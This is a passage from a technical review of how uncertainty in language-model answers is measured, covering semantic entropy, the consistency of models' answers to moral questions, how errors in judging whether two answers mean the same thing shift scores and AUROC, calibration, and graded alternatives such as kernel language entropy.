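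With only two groups, "it depends" fits in neither. When models declined to answer, Scherrer and colleagues told them not to decline, and left out any answers that still named neither action. A similar rule would discard the last four of the eight answers about meat and give an entropy of 0. If a model gave no valid answer at all, Scherrer and colleagues set the probability of each action to 0.5, which makes the model look as uncertain as possible.

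Some later work keeps this approach. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured the same kind of entropy over six repeated answers, after telling models to avoid neutrality and use at most 50 words. It found the models generally consistent, but the instruction to avoid neutrality meant that a model couldn't say a question has no clear answer, even if that was its considered view.

Allowing a neutral position solves part of this problem. For *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) wrote roughly 8,000 questions, including translations, on more than 300 topics. They used Llama 3 to label free answers as supporting a topic, opposing it or, in some cases, neutral. Its labels agreed substantially with those of two other models (median kappa 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

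The large models they tested were about as consistent as the 165 people they surveyed, but much less consistent on some topics than others. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, on a measure of inconsistency with a maximum of 0.46 for two positions. Some of the inconsistency on euthanasia may be reasonable, because the questions cover both whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal, and a person can coherently answer yes to one and no to the other. Moore and colleagues expected less consistency across such questions than across paraphrases, and they warn that these labels may not capture the complexity of free answers.

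*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale for essays, articles and other texts on 212 political issues. The scale runs from "only pro" through "mostly pro", "neutral/ambivalent" and "mostly con" to "only con", with refusals as a sixth category. Two people who labelled 500 texts disagreed on only 14. The best labelling program scored 0.77 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and 0.88 with "only" and "mostly" merged. Most of its errors confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never mistook support for opposition.

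Each of the eight models they tested had a majority position on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of 212, and on 111 of these the position was for or against rather than neutral. Researchers still use the scale, for example in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which compares models' texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. But the middle category is broad. The instructions in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), slightly altered from the original ones, put neutral descriptions and balanced lists of pros and cons in the same class. "It depends" would probably go there too, so the answers about meat would get 0.69.

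In *SaGE* (2024), Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues compared reasons instead. They took 10,000 moral questions, wrote five paraphrases of each and collected answers from 11 models. For every answer, a language model wrote a "rule of thumb", a general judgement about right and wrong that the answer seemed to follow. They used embeddings to measure how similar the rules were. On 500 questions that people had also judged, the score based on rules correlated slightly better with the human judgements (0.592) than the score based on answers (0.561).

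GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers had the highest consistency score, 0.681, but its rules of thumb scored only 0.478. This could mean that the model gave similar answers for different reasons, but the rules may also contain reasons that the model never gave. One example in the instructions turns the answer "It is never worth it", about fighting a losing battle, into a rule about cowardice. The formula in the paper also appears to be missing a minus sign. As printed, it gives five identical rules a score above 1, and with the minus sign restored, it gives them the lowest score instead of the highest. The published figures presumably come from a different version of the formula.

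Another approach is to translate answers into logic. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) uses one with symbols for what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. "It is wrong to eat meat" translates to "eating meat is forbidden", which contradicts "Eating meat is permissible". "It depends on how the animals lived" becomes a pair of conditional statements, while a description of both sides contains no moral claim to translate. The method can therefore separate conditional answers from descriptions of both sides, which the scale in *IssueBench* merges.

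Nokhiz and colleagues gave three fairly small models three versions of each question and asked them to reason as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist. Language models and human annotators translated the answers, and the researchers checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate reached 78% in the worst case and was negligible in others. The high figure is hard to interpret because the three versions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some changes of verdict may have been appropriate.

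### Asking for a verdict changes the answer

A model's judgement of a moral conflict also depends on whether the prompt demands a verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models had to blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

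Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave the models some of the stories without any instructions and had another model sort the free replies into the same five categories. On unaltered stories, 21% of these replies contained no verdict, compared with 2% or less under two of the prompts that asked for one. The models blamed only the narrator in 9.2% of the free replies, compared with 38.2% when the prompt asked for a verdict first. An entropy computed from forced verdicts may therefore be a poor guide to the advice that users normally see.

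People found the free replies hard to sort as well. Two annotators chose the same category for 66% of a sample that deliberately included many unclear cases (a kappa of 0.57). They often disagreed on whether a reply blamed no one or gave no verdict, and on whether it blamed the narrator or everyone. Agreement rose to 89% (a kappa of 0.76) when van Nuenen and Sachdeva reduced the categories to whether the narrator was at fault, but this coarser grouping counts "you were both wrong" as the same answer as "you alone were wrong".

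### What does a high score mean without a right answer?

For trivia questions and some moral questions, one can check whether a high uncertainty score goes with wrong answers. In the clear-cut scenarios of Scherrer and colleagues, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, a high score indicates a problem with the model. Contested questions have no accepted answer, so nobody can compute an AUROC, and a high score has several possible explanations.

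A model's answers to a moral question may vary because it doesn't know a relevant fact. Moral questions often have factual parts, and a model's verdict on fishing may vary because it has no stable answer on whether fish feel pain. The answers may also vary because the question has several defensible answers. Semantic entropy doesn't distinguish these two causes, as with the question about *The Jungle Book*. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives another factual example, a question about a game that has 256 levels in total but only 21 before the difficulty stops rising. Both numbers are valid answers, but a predictor trained on semantic entropy still gave the model a 73.8% chance of being wrong.

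A model can give balanced answers and still have low entropy. If it answers "it depends" on every run, its entropy is 0, and every user gets a description of the controversy. If it alternates between a firm yes and a firm no, its entropy is 0.69, and each user gets a one-sided verdict chosen at random.

The score can also reflect sensitivity to wording, and here the measures of Scherrer and colleagues help. If we give each wording of a question equal weight and pool the answers, the entropy splits exactly into two parts:

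H(pooled) = average H(within one wording) + D,

where D is the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the answers to each wording differ from the pooled answers. The following cases each use two wordings.

| Answers | Within one wording | D | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half yes, half no under both wordings | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always yes under one, always no under the other | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
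| Always "it depends" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary semantic entropy uses a single wording, so it would show no uncertainty in the second case. On the clear-cut scenarios, three of OpenAI's smallest models were fairly certain under each wording but changed their choice with the wording or the order of the options. Some small models from Google and BigScience were consistent across wordings but uncertain under each one.

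The two parts are related, though. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the entropy of repeated verdicts, divided by its maximum, and then rewrote the stories without changing the conflict or with small persuasive additions. At an entropy of 0.05, they estimated that a model would change its verdict 15% to 25% of the time. At 0.4, which is close to an even split between two verdicts, they estimated 35% to 55%. Small changes such as removing a sentence altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as asking again with the same wording. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. High entropy on one wording therefore suggests that other wordings may change the verdict, but it doesn't identify the cause.

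There is some evidence that high semantic entropy can indicate a question on which people disagree. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) compared semantic entropy with how much human graders disagreed about the same student work. The relationship varied between subjects and was most useful for tasks that required interpretation. Grading is closer to moral judgement than trivia is, but graders share a marking scheme, which moral questions lack.

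A low score does not prove good judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained by rewarding its own moral arguments. On the ambiguous scenarios of Scherrer and colleagues, changing the order of the options reversed the model's choice in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But when the researchers presented conflicts from each side's point of view, the model agreed with both narrators almost as often after training (44.0%) as before (45.3%).

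## How much does a wrong judgement of sameness change the score?

Two reasonable judges can sort the same hedged, imprecise or moral answers into different groups. Disagreeing over one pair may change the semantic entropy by almost nothing or by its whole range, depending on how often the model gives those answers. The effect on error detection also depends on which questions the judge makes mistakes on, since AUROC compares questions with one another. When Hoche and colleagues changed only how answers were compared, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose by 0.116, but most of the gain came from two of their six question sets.

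### Splits and merges

Suppose a group holds a share p + q of the answers, and a judge splits it into parts with shares p and q. The group's contribution to the entropy changes from −(p + q) ln(p + q) to −p ln p − q ln q. The other groups stay as they were, so the entropy rises by

−p ln p − q ln q + (p + q) ln(p + q) = (p + q) h(p/(p + q)),

where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the entropy of two groups with shares x and 1 − x. The largest value of h is ln 2, when the two parts are equal, so a split adds at most (p + q) ln 2. Merging two groups with shares p and q lowers the entropy by the same amount that splitting them would add.

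In a made-up example, a model says ten times where a composer was born, and a judge wrongly separates "Linz" from "Linz, Austria".

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy with the Linz answers together | Entropy with them apart | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vienna" 8, "Linz" 1, "Linz, Austria" 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| "Vienna" 4, "Linz" 3, "Linz, Austria" 3 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 0.42 |
| "Linz" 9, "Linz, Austria" 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
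| "Linz" 5, "Linz, Austria" 5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The same mistake changes the score by 0.14 when both answers are rare and by 0.69 when they make up the whole sample. Misjudging even one unusual wording can matter if the rest of its group is large, as in the third row.

A judge that makes several mistakes can change the score more. Splitting a group with share P into m equal parts adds P ln m to the score. If the judge puts ten wordings of one answer into ten separate groups, the score is 2.30 instead of 0.

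### Which errors affect detection?

Wrong splits lower the AUROC when they fall mainly on questions that the model answers correctly. If they raised every question's score by the same amount, the ranking of the questions would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. If Linz is the right answer and the model words it in two ways equally often, the judge in the table wrongly counts two answers, which gives a score of 0.69. On another question, the model might name one wrong city eight times and a different wrong city twice, which gives a score of 0.50, so the judge's mistake makes the right answer look more doubtful than the wrong one.

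Wrong merges hide the most disagreement when they join two large groups of answers. Suppose a model answers "Vienna" five times, "Linz" four times and "Graz" once, which gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging "Vienna" with "Linz" lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the model instead answers "Vienna" eight times and the other two cities once each, merging "Linz" with "Graz" lowers the entropy only from 0.64 to 0.50, and a user can still see that the answers vary.

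In the worst case, the judge treats all the samples as the same. *Functional Entropy* (2026) applies semantic entropy to computer code, where an NLI model often puts all the sampled programs in one group. The entropy is then 0 whether or not the code is right, so detection of wrong code is close to chance. Grouping the programs by what they do gave more groups and better detection, although the gain for Java was only moderate. Another score computed from the NLI groups failed in the same way, so the entropy formula was not the cause.

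Wrong splits can also offset the bias from small samples. The discrete score tends to be too low because ten answers miss some meanings, and McCabe and colleagues note that a judge that splits too often may push it back up. The two errors won't reliably cancel, because missing meanings lower the score mostly on questions where the model has many different answers, while wrong splits can raise it on questions where the model has only one.

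### Comparing programs with a person

McCabe and colleagues tested how well programs group answers by comparing them with a single human annotator. They had GPT-4 Turbo write questions with several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and kept 131. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and the annotator sorted the answers by meaning.

They used three measures of agreement, all of which equal 1 when two groupings match exactly:

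- Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the program and the person agree about "same" or "different".
- The Fowlkes–Mallows index considers only pairs that at least one of them merged. It takes the share of the program's merged pairs that the person also merged, and the share of the person's merged pairs that the program also merged, and is the square root of their product.
- Normalised mutual information measures how much one grouping tells us about the other. It is 0 if knowing an answer's group in one gives no information about its group in the other.

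The measures can differ a lot. Suppose a person sorts ten answers into groups of eight and two, and consider two programs that each make one mistake.

| Program's groups | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information | Entropy (correct value 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| One answer split off from the eight | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The program that merges everything still scores 0.80 on the Fowlkes–Mallows index, although it has removed all the disagreement that semantic entropy is supposed to measure. Mutual information reveals this error more clearly.

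The following results are for the questions on which the person found more than one meaning.

| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, testing entailment both ways | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NLI model, without the question | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, strict distance limit | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, loose distance limit | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

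The two entailment judges did about equally well, and McCabe and colleagues chose the NLI model because it costs less. Embeddings were competitive when the limit on distance was strict but did badly when it was loose. With a loose limit, their pattern of scores resembles that of the program that puts all ten answers in one group.

Agreement of around 0.85 can still leave a large error in the score. In the made-up example, it corresponds to one misplaced answer in ten and an entropy of 0.80 instead of 0.50. Real errors may be distributed differently, so the example is only a rough guide to their effect. The agreement figure also relies on one annotator, and people often disagree about whether one statement follows from another. A second annotator might have agreed with the first only slightly more than the programs did.

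### Replacing only the comparison

Hoche and colleagues measured more directly how changing the comparison affects the AUROC, keeping the scoring rule fixed. They first tested existing comparisons on up to 1,000 pairs of answers of each kind, where they knew whether the answers should match. The table gives the average similarity before and after they trained their own comparison model.

| Pair of answers | Should they match? | Existing method | Trained model |
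|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence naming Charles Darwin as an author, and the same sentence with Alfred Wallace | No | 0.91 (embeddings) | 0.45 |
| "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and the same sentence with Jack Nicholson | No | 0.87 (the language model's internal state) | 0.35 |
| The shortest and longest right answers to a question | Yes | 0.29 (NLI) | 0.80 |
| A full sentence and a bare name | Yes | 0.27 (NLI) | 0.57 |

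The embeddings mostly reflected topic and wording, so two answers could score as similar even when they differed in the one name that mattered. The NLI model had the opposite problem and gave low scores to answers that agreed. In one example, the short answer is "Charles Darwin" and the long one adds that he published the book in 1859. The short answer doesn't entail the date, so an NLI model should reject that direction. But the long answer normally entails the short one, and if the model had always detected this, the average over both directions would have been at least 0.5. The average was 0.29, so the model often missed valid entailments too.

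To train their replacement, Hoche and colleagues had Llama 3.1 answer 3,160 questions ten times each, and another model marked the answers against a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. In each training step, the comparison model sees two right answers, a and b, and a wrong answer, w, all to the same question. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

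max(0, s(a, w) − s(a, b) + 0.2),

where s is the similarity of two answers. The loss reaches 0 once the two right answers are more similar to each other than a is to w by at least 0.2.

With the best scoring rule, the average AUROC was 0.759 when the training data included wrong answers to the same question. It fell to 0.705 when the wrong answers came from other questions, since the model could then tell answers apart by topic alone. Without any wrong answers it fell to 0.650, below the 0.679 the model scored before training. A model seems to need examples of how two answers to one question can differ, as well as examples of paraphrases.

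The test covered six language models, three of which also accept images. Each model answered questions from three sets, giving 18 combinations of model and question set. Hoche and colleagues report an improvement in 120 of 126 comparisons across several scoring rules. Eighteen of the 126 involve a score that uses a single answer, where the trained model only decides how much weight each word gets. In their detailed results, 105 of the other 108 improved. Semantic entropy improved in all 18 combinations, but by very different amounts.

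| Question set | AUROC with NLI | AUROC with trained model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.577 | 0.840 |
| WebQuestions (web searches) | 0.488 | 0.719 |
| OKVQA (images, needing outside knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.733 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.674 | 0.725 |
| VizWiz (photos taken by blind people) | 0.644 | 0.675 |
| ADVQA (images, with deliberately hard questions) | 0.637 | 0.666 |
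| Average | 0.610 | 0.726 |

The gain is about 0.25 on the trivia and web questions and averages 0.05 on the other four sets. On the web questions, semantic entropy with the NLI model was slightly worse than guessing. Changing the scoring rule mattered less. When Hoche and colleagues kept the NLI model but used graded similarities instead of groups, the best rule reached 0.682.

The trained model also needs a cut-off above which two answers count as the same. Hoche and colleagues chose 0.5 in advance, to avoid tuning it on the test questions. The average scores of 0.45 for the Darwin and Wallace sentences and 0.57 for the bare names are close to this cut-off, so the model probably still misjudges many such pairs. When Hoche and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy rose steadily from 0.656 to 0.751. That increase is almost as large as the gain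 from replacing the NLI model. A higher cut-off makes more groups, so wrong merges seem to have done more harm than wrong splits in this test.

### Are all right answers equivalent?

The training assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing. This is close to true for "What is the capital of France?" but false for "Name a continent on Earth", which has seven right answers. If the training data contain questions like the second, the model learns to place "Africa" near "Asia". That could raise the AUROC, because a language model that alternates between right answers would then get a low uncertainty score. But the comparison would measure something closer to whether both answers are acceptable than whether they mean the same thing.

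The training also includes no comparisons between two wrong answers, so the model is never directly trained to separate "Madrid" from "Rome" as capitals of France. If it treated them as the same answer, a language model that kept changing its wrong answer would look certain.

Hoche and colleagues reply that the comparison model never receives correctness labels, so it learns equivalence rather than truth. In their example, it gives a similarity of 0.975 to two sentences naming Paris as the capital and 0.980 to two naming Madrid. This is weak evidence because each pair contains the same words in a different order. The rise in AUROC is better evidence, because a model that grouped most wrong answers together would detect them poorly. A direct check would compare the model's groups with human-made ones, including groups of wrong answers.

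### Why earlier studies found little difference

According to Hoche and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues found that switching judges made little difference. This fits McCabe and colleagues' comparison with a human annotator, in which the NLI model and GPT-4o-mini did about equally well. Hoche and colleagues argue that switching judges has little effect if none is suited to the task.

Another likely reason is the length of the answers. McCabe and colleagues reused the *Nature* study's instruction to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence". Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on length or form, so the NLI model had to judge many of the uneven pairs it handles badly. On short trivia answers, Kuhn and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.83 with an NLI judge, about the same as the trained model's 0.84 on longer answers. The studies also used different language models and marking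 methods, so length may not explain the whole difference. But the choice of judge probably matters much less when answers are short and similar in form than when a model answers freely, as it would for most users.

If some meanings usually come in long answers and others in short ones, a judge that struggles with long answers can also make different levels of uncertainty look the same. Suppose a judge never merges different meanings and always recognises two short answers of "Vienna" as the same, but matches two long answers about Linz only half the time. If the model gives each city equally often, the judge labels 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 37.5% of random pairs "same". If the model answers "Vienna" one time in six and otherwise Linz, the share is (1/6)² + 0.5 × (5/6)², which is also 37.5%, although the true entropies are 0.69 and 0.45. A judge that recognised matching answers about either city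 75% of the time would label 37.5% of pairs "same" in the first case and 54% in the second, so one could tell the cases apart.

Patterns among three or more answers can separate such cases, but that takes more data. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, work out how much more when there are at least three meanings. In their model, a judge labels two answers "same" with probability q if they differ in meaning and q + Δw if they share one. A small Δ makes the judge barely better than chance, and w can vary from one meaning to another. With three meanings and n answers, an even-handed judge, whose w is the same for every meaning, allows a reliable estimate of the entropy as long as Δ shrinks more slowly than n^(−3/4) as n grows. For almost any uneven judge, Δ must shrink more slowly than n^(−5/8), even if we know exactly how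 uneven the judge is and even if it recognises every meaning at least as well as the even-handed judge does.

At Δ = 0.001, these rates correspond to about 10,000 and 63,000 answers, ignoring constant factors. The result means that making a judge better at recognising some meanings but not others can make the entropy harder to estimate. It doesn't give the error in an ordinary score, because nobody samples that many answers to one question and real judges are far better than chance.

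### Marking answers is also a judgement of sameness

Most evaluations, like the one in the *Nature* study, judge sameness once to measure uncertainty and again to mark answers right or wrong, because marking usually means comparing an answer with a reference answer.

The oldest way of marking answers counts the words they share with a reference answer. McCabe and colleagues note that Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts and compares its length with theirs. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong. If the reference is that full sentence, the answer "The capital of France is London" scores 0.83 and counts as right.

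Most recent studies ask a language model instead. McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate from 0 to 100 how consistent each answer was with the reference. Hoche and colleagues told Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) to compare the texts without giving its own opinion of the facts. In the open-ended part of their medical study, Testoni and Calixto used GPT-5-mini, whose marks agreed with a clinician's 89% of the time (kappa 0.78).

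Even random marking errors affect the result. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, and b the share marked right that are really wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the entropy, the measured AUROC is

0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5).

If both shares are 11%, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.73. That drop is larger than many of the differences between competing scores. But random errors lower the measured AUROC of every score being compared, so they don't usually change which score ranks best.

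An uncertainty score can look better than it is when the same error affects both the judgement of whether answers match each other and the judgement of whether the best answer is correct. Suppose a model names an author as "Mark Twain" on half of its runs and "Samuel Clemens" on the rest, and its best answer is "Samuel Clemens". These are the same man, so the model is consistent and right. If the judge treats the names as different answers, the entropy is 0.69 instead of 0. If it also marks "Samuel Clemens" wrong because the reference is "Mark Twain", the evaluation counts this as a successful detection of a wrong answer.

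This is more likely when one model does both jobs, as GPT-5-mini did for Testoni and Calixto. Hoche and colleagues used one model to mark their training answers and another to mark the test answers, but both may apply the same standard, such as accepting any long answer that contains the reference. The trained comparison model would then learn that standard and score higher on the test as a result. Some of the gain in AUROC may come from this, which is fine for users who share the standard but not for those who need a stricter one.

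### Calibration depends on the grouping

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Someone who wants a model to answer only when it is at least 80% sure also needs its confidence values to be accurate. A model is calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the questions where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at other levels.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration relative to a function B that assigns every answer to a group. The model's confidence is the share of its answers in the largest group, and the model is right if B puts the reference answer in that group. The definition works for any B, and a model may be calibrated under one grouping but not another.

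In a made-up example, a model gives people's full dates of birth. It always gets the year right. On every question, 40% of its answers agree on one full date, which is correct for one person in five. The model is perfectly calibrated if we group its answers by year, with 100% confidence and 100% accuracy, but overconfident if we group them by full date, with 40% confidence and 20% accuracy. We can't use calibration to choose between groupings, because a grouping that put every possible answer in a single group would give any model 100% confidence and 100% accuracy.

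Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a model will be calibrated for a grouping if it can easily predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be spread over the groups. They tested this in more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, with 50 sampled answers per question. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident. On mathematics, calibration was also poor when models reasoned in writing first, since a model often can't predict its answer before reasoning. These results apply to the groupings used in the experiments. Most of the mathematics tests grouped responses by their final answer, and the other tests used a language model to group them.

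The confidence also depends on how it is calculated from the groups. Lamb and colleagues compare seven ways of turning the same NLI groups into confidences, such as counting the answers in each group or averaging their probabilities, and find that none is always best.

Even a small change in the grouping can make a model look better or worse calibrated. Testoni and Calixto convert entropy into a confidence score that is highest when all ten answers match. If they do this by dividing the entropy by its maximum for ten answers, moving one answer out of a group of ten lowers the confidence on that question by 14 percentage points. On their open-ended medical questions, GPT-5.1 had an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 69%. A stricter grouping would have narrowed that gap, so its size depends partly on how the judge grouped the answers.

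Their main comparison depends less on the grouping. They added a sentence describing the patient as either heterosexual or homosexual, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 0.6 points in one case and 3.8 in the other. The Brier score, which measures the squared difference between confidence and correctness, improved by 4.4% with "heterosexual" and worsened by 5.3% with "homosexual". A judge that splits too many answers would probably do so about equally often under both descriptions, so most of its error would cancel out unless one description led the model to write longer or more varied answers.

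## Can uncertainty be measured without sorting answers into groups?

Several methods measure how much a model's answers vary without putting each answer in exactly one group. Some use degrees of similarity, while others track doubt about whether answers are equivalent or start from how bad a wrong answer would be. They avoid some faults of grouping, and most did better than semantic entropy in their authors' tests. But they all still need a standard of sameness, which is built into a similarity scale, a threshold, a loss function or a list of phrases. Liang and colleagues treat two-way entailment, language-model judges and embeddings alike as ways to supply a relation between texts from outside the model. That relation determines which differences in meaning can affect the score.

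### From similarities to an entropy

If similarity of meaning comes in degrees, as Goodman held, an uncertainty score could use those degrees directly. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as "apple" from "house". Their method replaces the groups with a table of similarities.

Two answers, A and B, have a similarity s between 0 and 1. The similarities form a square table, and dividing each entry by the number of answers makes the diagonal add up to 1.

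| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | s/2 |
| **B** | s/2 | 1/2 |

Such a table has two eigenvalues, which measure its strength along independent directions. Here they are (1 + s)/2, for what the answers share, and (1 − s)/2, for how they differ. They add up to 1, so they can take the place of the group probabilities in the entropy formula:

H = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ,

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues. This is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics. If s = 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the entropy is 0, as for one group. If s = 0, both are 1/2 and the entropy is 0.69, as for two equal groups. A similarity of 0.5 gives 0.56, and 0.9 gives 0.20.

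Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any grouping of answers, some table of similarities between them gives the same value as semantic entropy. For "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the table has a 1 where two answers mean the same thing and a 0 elsewhere. Divided by 3, it has eigenvalues 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The entropy of these eigenvalues is 0.64, which is also the semantic entropy when the answers are sorted into a group of two and a group of one.

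Not every table of similarities works. If a judge matches "France" with both "Paris" and "Lyon" but keeps those two apart, one eigenvalue is −0.14, and the formula has no value because a negative number has no real logarithm. Nikitin and colleagues avoid this by building the table in four steps:

1. An NLI model compares every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the two scores add up to a weight between 0 and 2.
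2. The answers become points in a graph, with the weights as the strengths of the links between them.
3. A formula called the heat kernel turns the links into similarities. It works as if heat placed on one answer spread along the links for a time t. The formula is K = e^(−tL), where L = D − W, W is the table of weights and D is a diagonal table with the total weight of each answer's links.
4. The program rescales the result so that every diagonal entry is 1 divided by the number of answers, then computes the entropy of the eigenvalues.

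The default value of t is 0.3. With that setting, ten answers get the following scores if every pair has the same relation.

| Relation between every two answers | Weight | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| One entails the other, the reverse is neutral | 1.5 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Neutral both ways | 1 | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Contradiction both ways | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

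Strict grouping treats the last three rows alike, but the new score distinguishes answers that differ in detail from answers that conflict. It can also rank two sets of answers in the opposite order from semantic entropy. Five answers of "Paris" and five of "Lyon" score 1.37, slightly more than ten answers that are all neutral towards one another, although semantic entropy is 0.69 for the first set and 2.30 for the second.

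The order of the answers no longer matters. "Paris", "France" and "Lyon" get an uncertainty score of 0.98 in all six orders, while the looser rule for biographies gives 0 or 0.64 depending on the order. Mistakes by the NLI model also affect the result less. If it labels one direction of a valid entailment as neutral, the weight between the two answers drops from 2 to 1.5, but they stay linked.

However, someone still has to choose the weights and t. At t = 0 no heat moves, so ten identical answers would score 2.30. At a very large t, the heat evens out and any set of linked answers scores close to 0. Counting a neutral pair as exactly half as similar as an equivalent one is also arbitrary. If a judge labels "prescribe lisinopril" and "prescribe enalapril" as neutral, the score treats them as partly alike, which may suit a student but not a pharmacist.

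### Does the finer scale detect more errors?

Nikitin and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 models and five question sets, using the same NLI model for both. Kernel language entropy did better in most of the 60 combinations of model and question set. For the two largest models, the average AUROCs were as follows.

| Model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
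| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

For Llama, P(True) achieved most of kernel language entropy's gain over semantic entropy without using a table of similarities. Across all the models, kernel language entropy had a clear advantage for those trained to follow instructions but only a marginal one for the others.

The models answered in full sentences, and NLI models often fail to recognize when full sentences mean the same thing. A graded score would help here even if the true meanings fell into neat groups, because it reduces the effect of wrongly separating equivalent answers. Hoche and colleagues gained more by replacing the method of comparing answers than by replacing the rule that turns the comparisons into a score, so the graded score's advantage might shrink with a more accurate comparison method.

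Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, argue that longer answers expose two gaps in grouping. It ignores how much the answers inside a group differ, and how far apart the groups are. Their method follows a known way of estimating entropy from the distances between neighbouring points, and works from the similarities between pairs of answers. A simplified formula shows the idea:

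U = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln((1/n) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ),

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of answers i and j. The inner sum is large for an answer with many close neighbours, so that answer adds little uncertainty. If all the similarities are 1 within groups and 0 between them, the inner average is the share of answers in the group, and U equals discrete semantic entropy. Nguyen and colleagues likewise prove that their full method generalises semantic entropy. They report better results on question answering, summarisation and translation with two models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.

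For two answers with similarity 0.5, the simplified formula gives 0.29 and the von Neumann entropy gives 0.56, although both give 0 when the similarity is 1 and 0.69 when it is 0. So the numbers can't be compared across methods, even when the judge and the answers are the same. Counting differences inside a group can also raise the measured uncertainty when only the wording differs, for example if "Paris" and "It's Paris" have a similarity of only 0.9.

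More flexible methods require more choices. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) let each answer belong partly to several groups, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the answers. They report more stable scores, especially with few samples. But a user has to choose how to balance embeddings and NLI, how many groups to use, how sharp membership should be, and how much rare meanings count. The membership formula also uses eigenvectors, whose signs are arbitrary, so two programs could get different memberships from the same similarities unless they fix the signs in the same way.

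### Keeping doubt about the judgement

A similarity of 0.5 could mean that two answers are half alike, or that the judge is unsure whether they are the same. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) deals with the second case. It assumes that the judge says "same" with probability p for answers that match and with a different probability q for answers that don't. An algorithm called spectral clustering then looks for groups that fit the whole pattern of verdicts. If the judge says an answer is the same as eight of the nine others in a group, the answer will probably join that group despite the one verdict of "different".

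Liu proves that, under certain conditions, the error from misgrouping shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of answers n grows. The proof assumes that mistakes are random and equally likely for all pairs of the same kind. A judge that regularly separates short answers from long ones breaks this assumption, and the algorithm could then treat short and long answers as separate groups. The algorithm also needs the number of groups, which must be supplied or estimated. The method still requires a definition of sameness, which Liu says users can choose to suit their needs.

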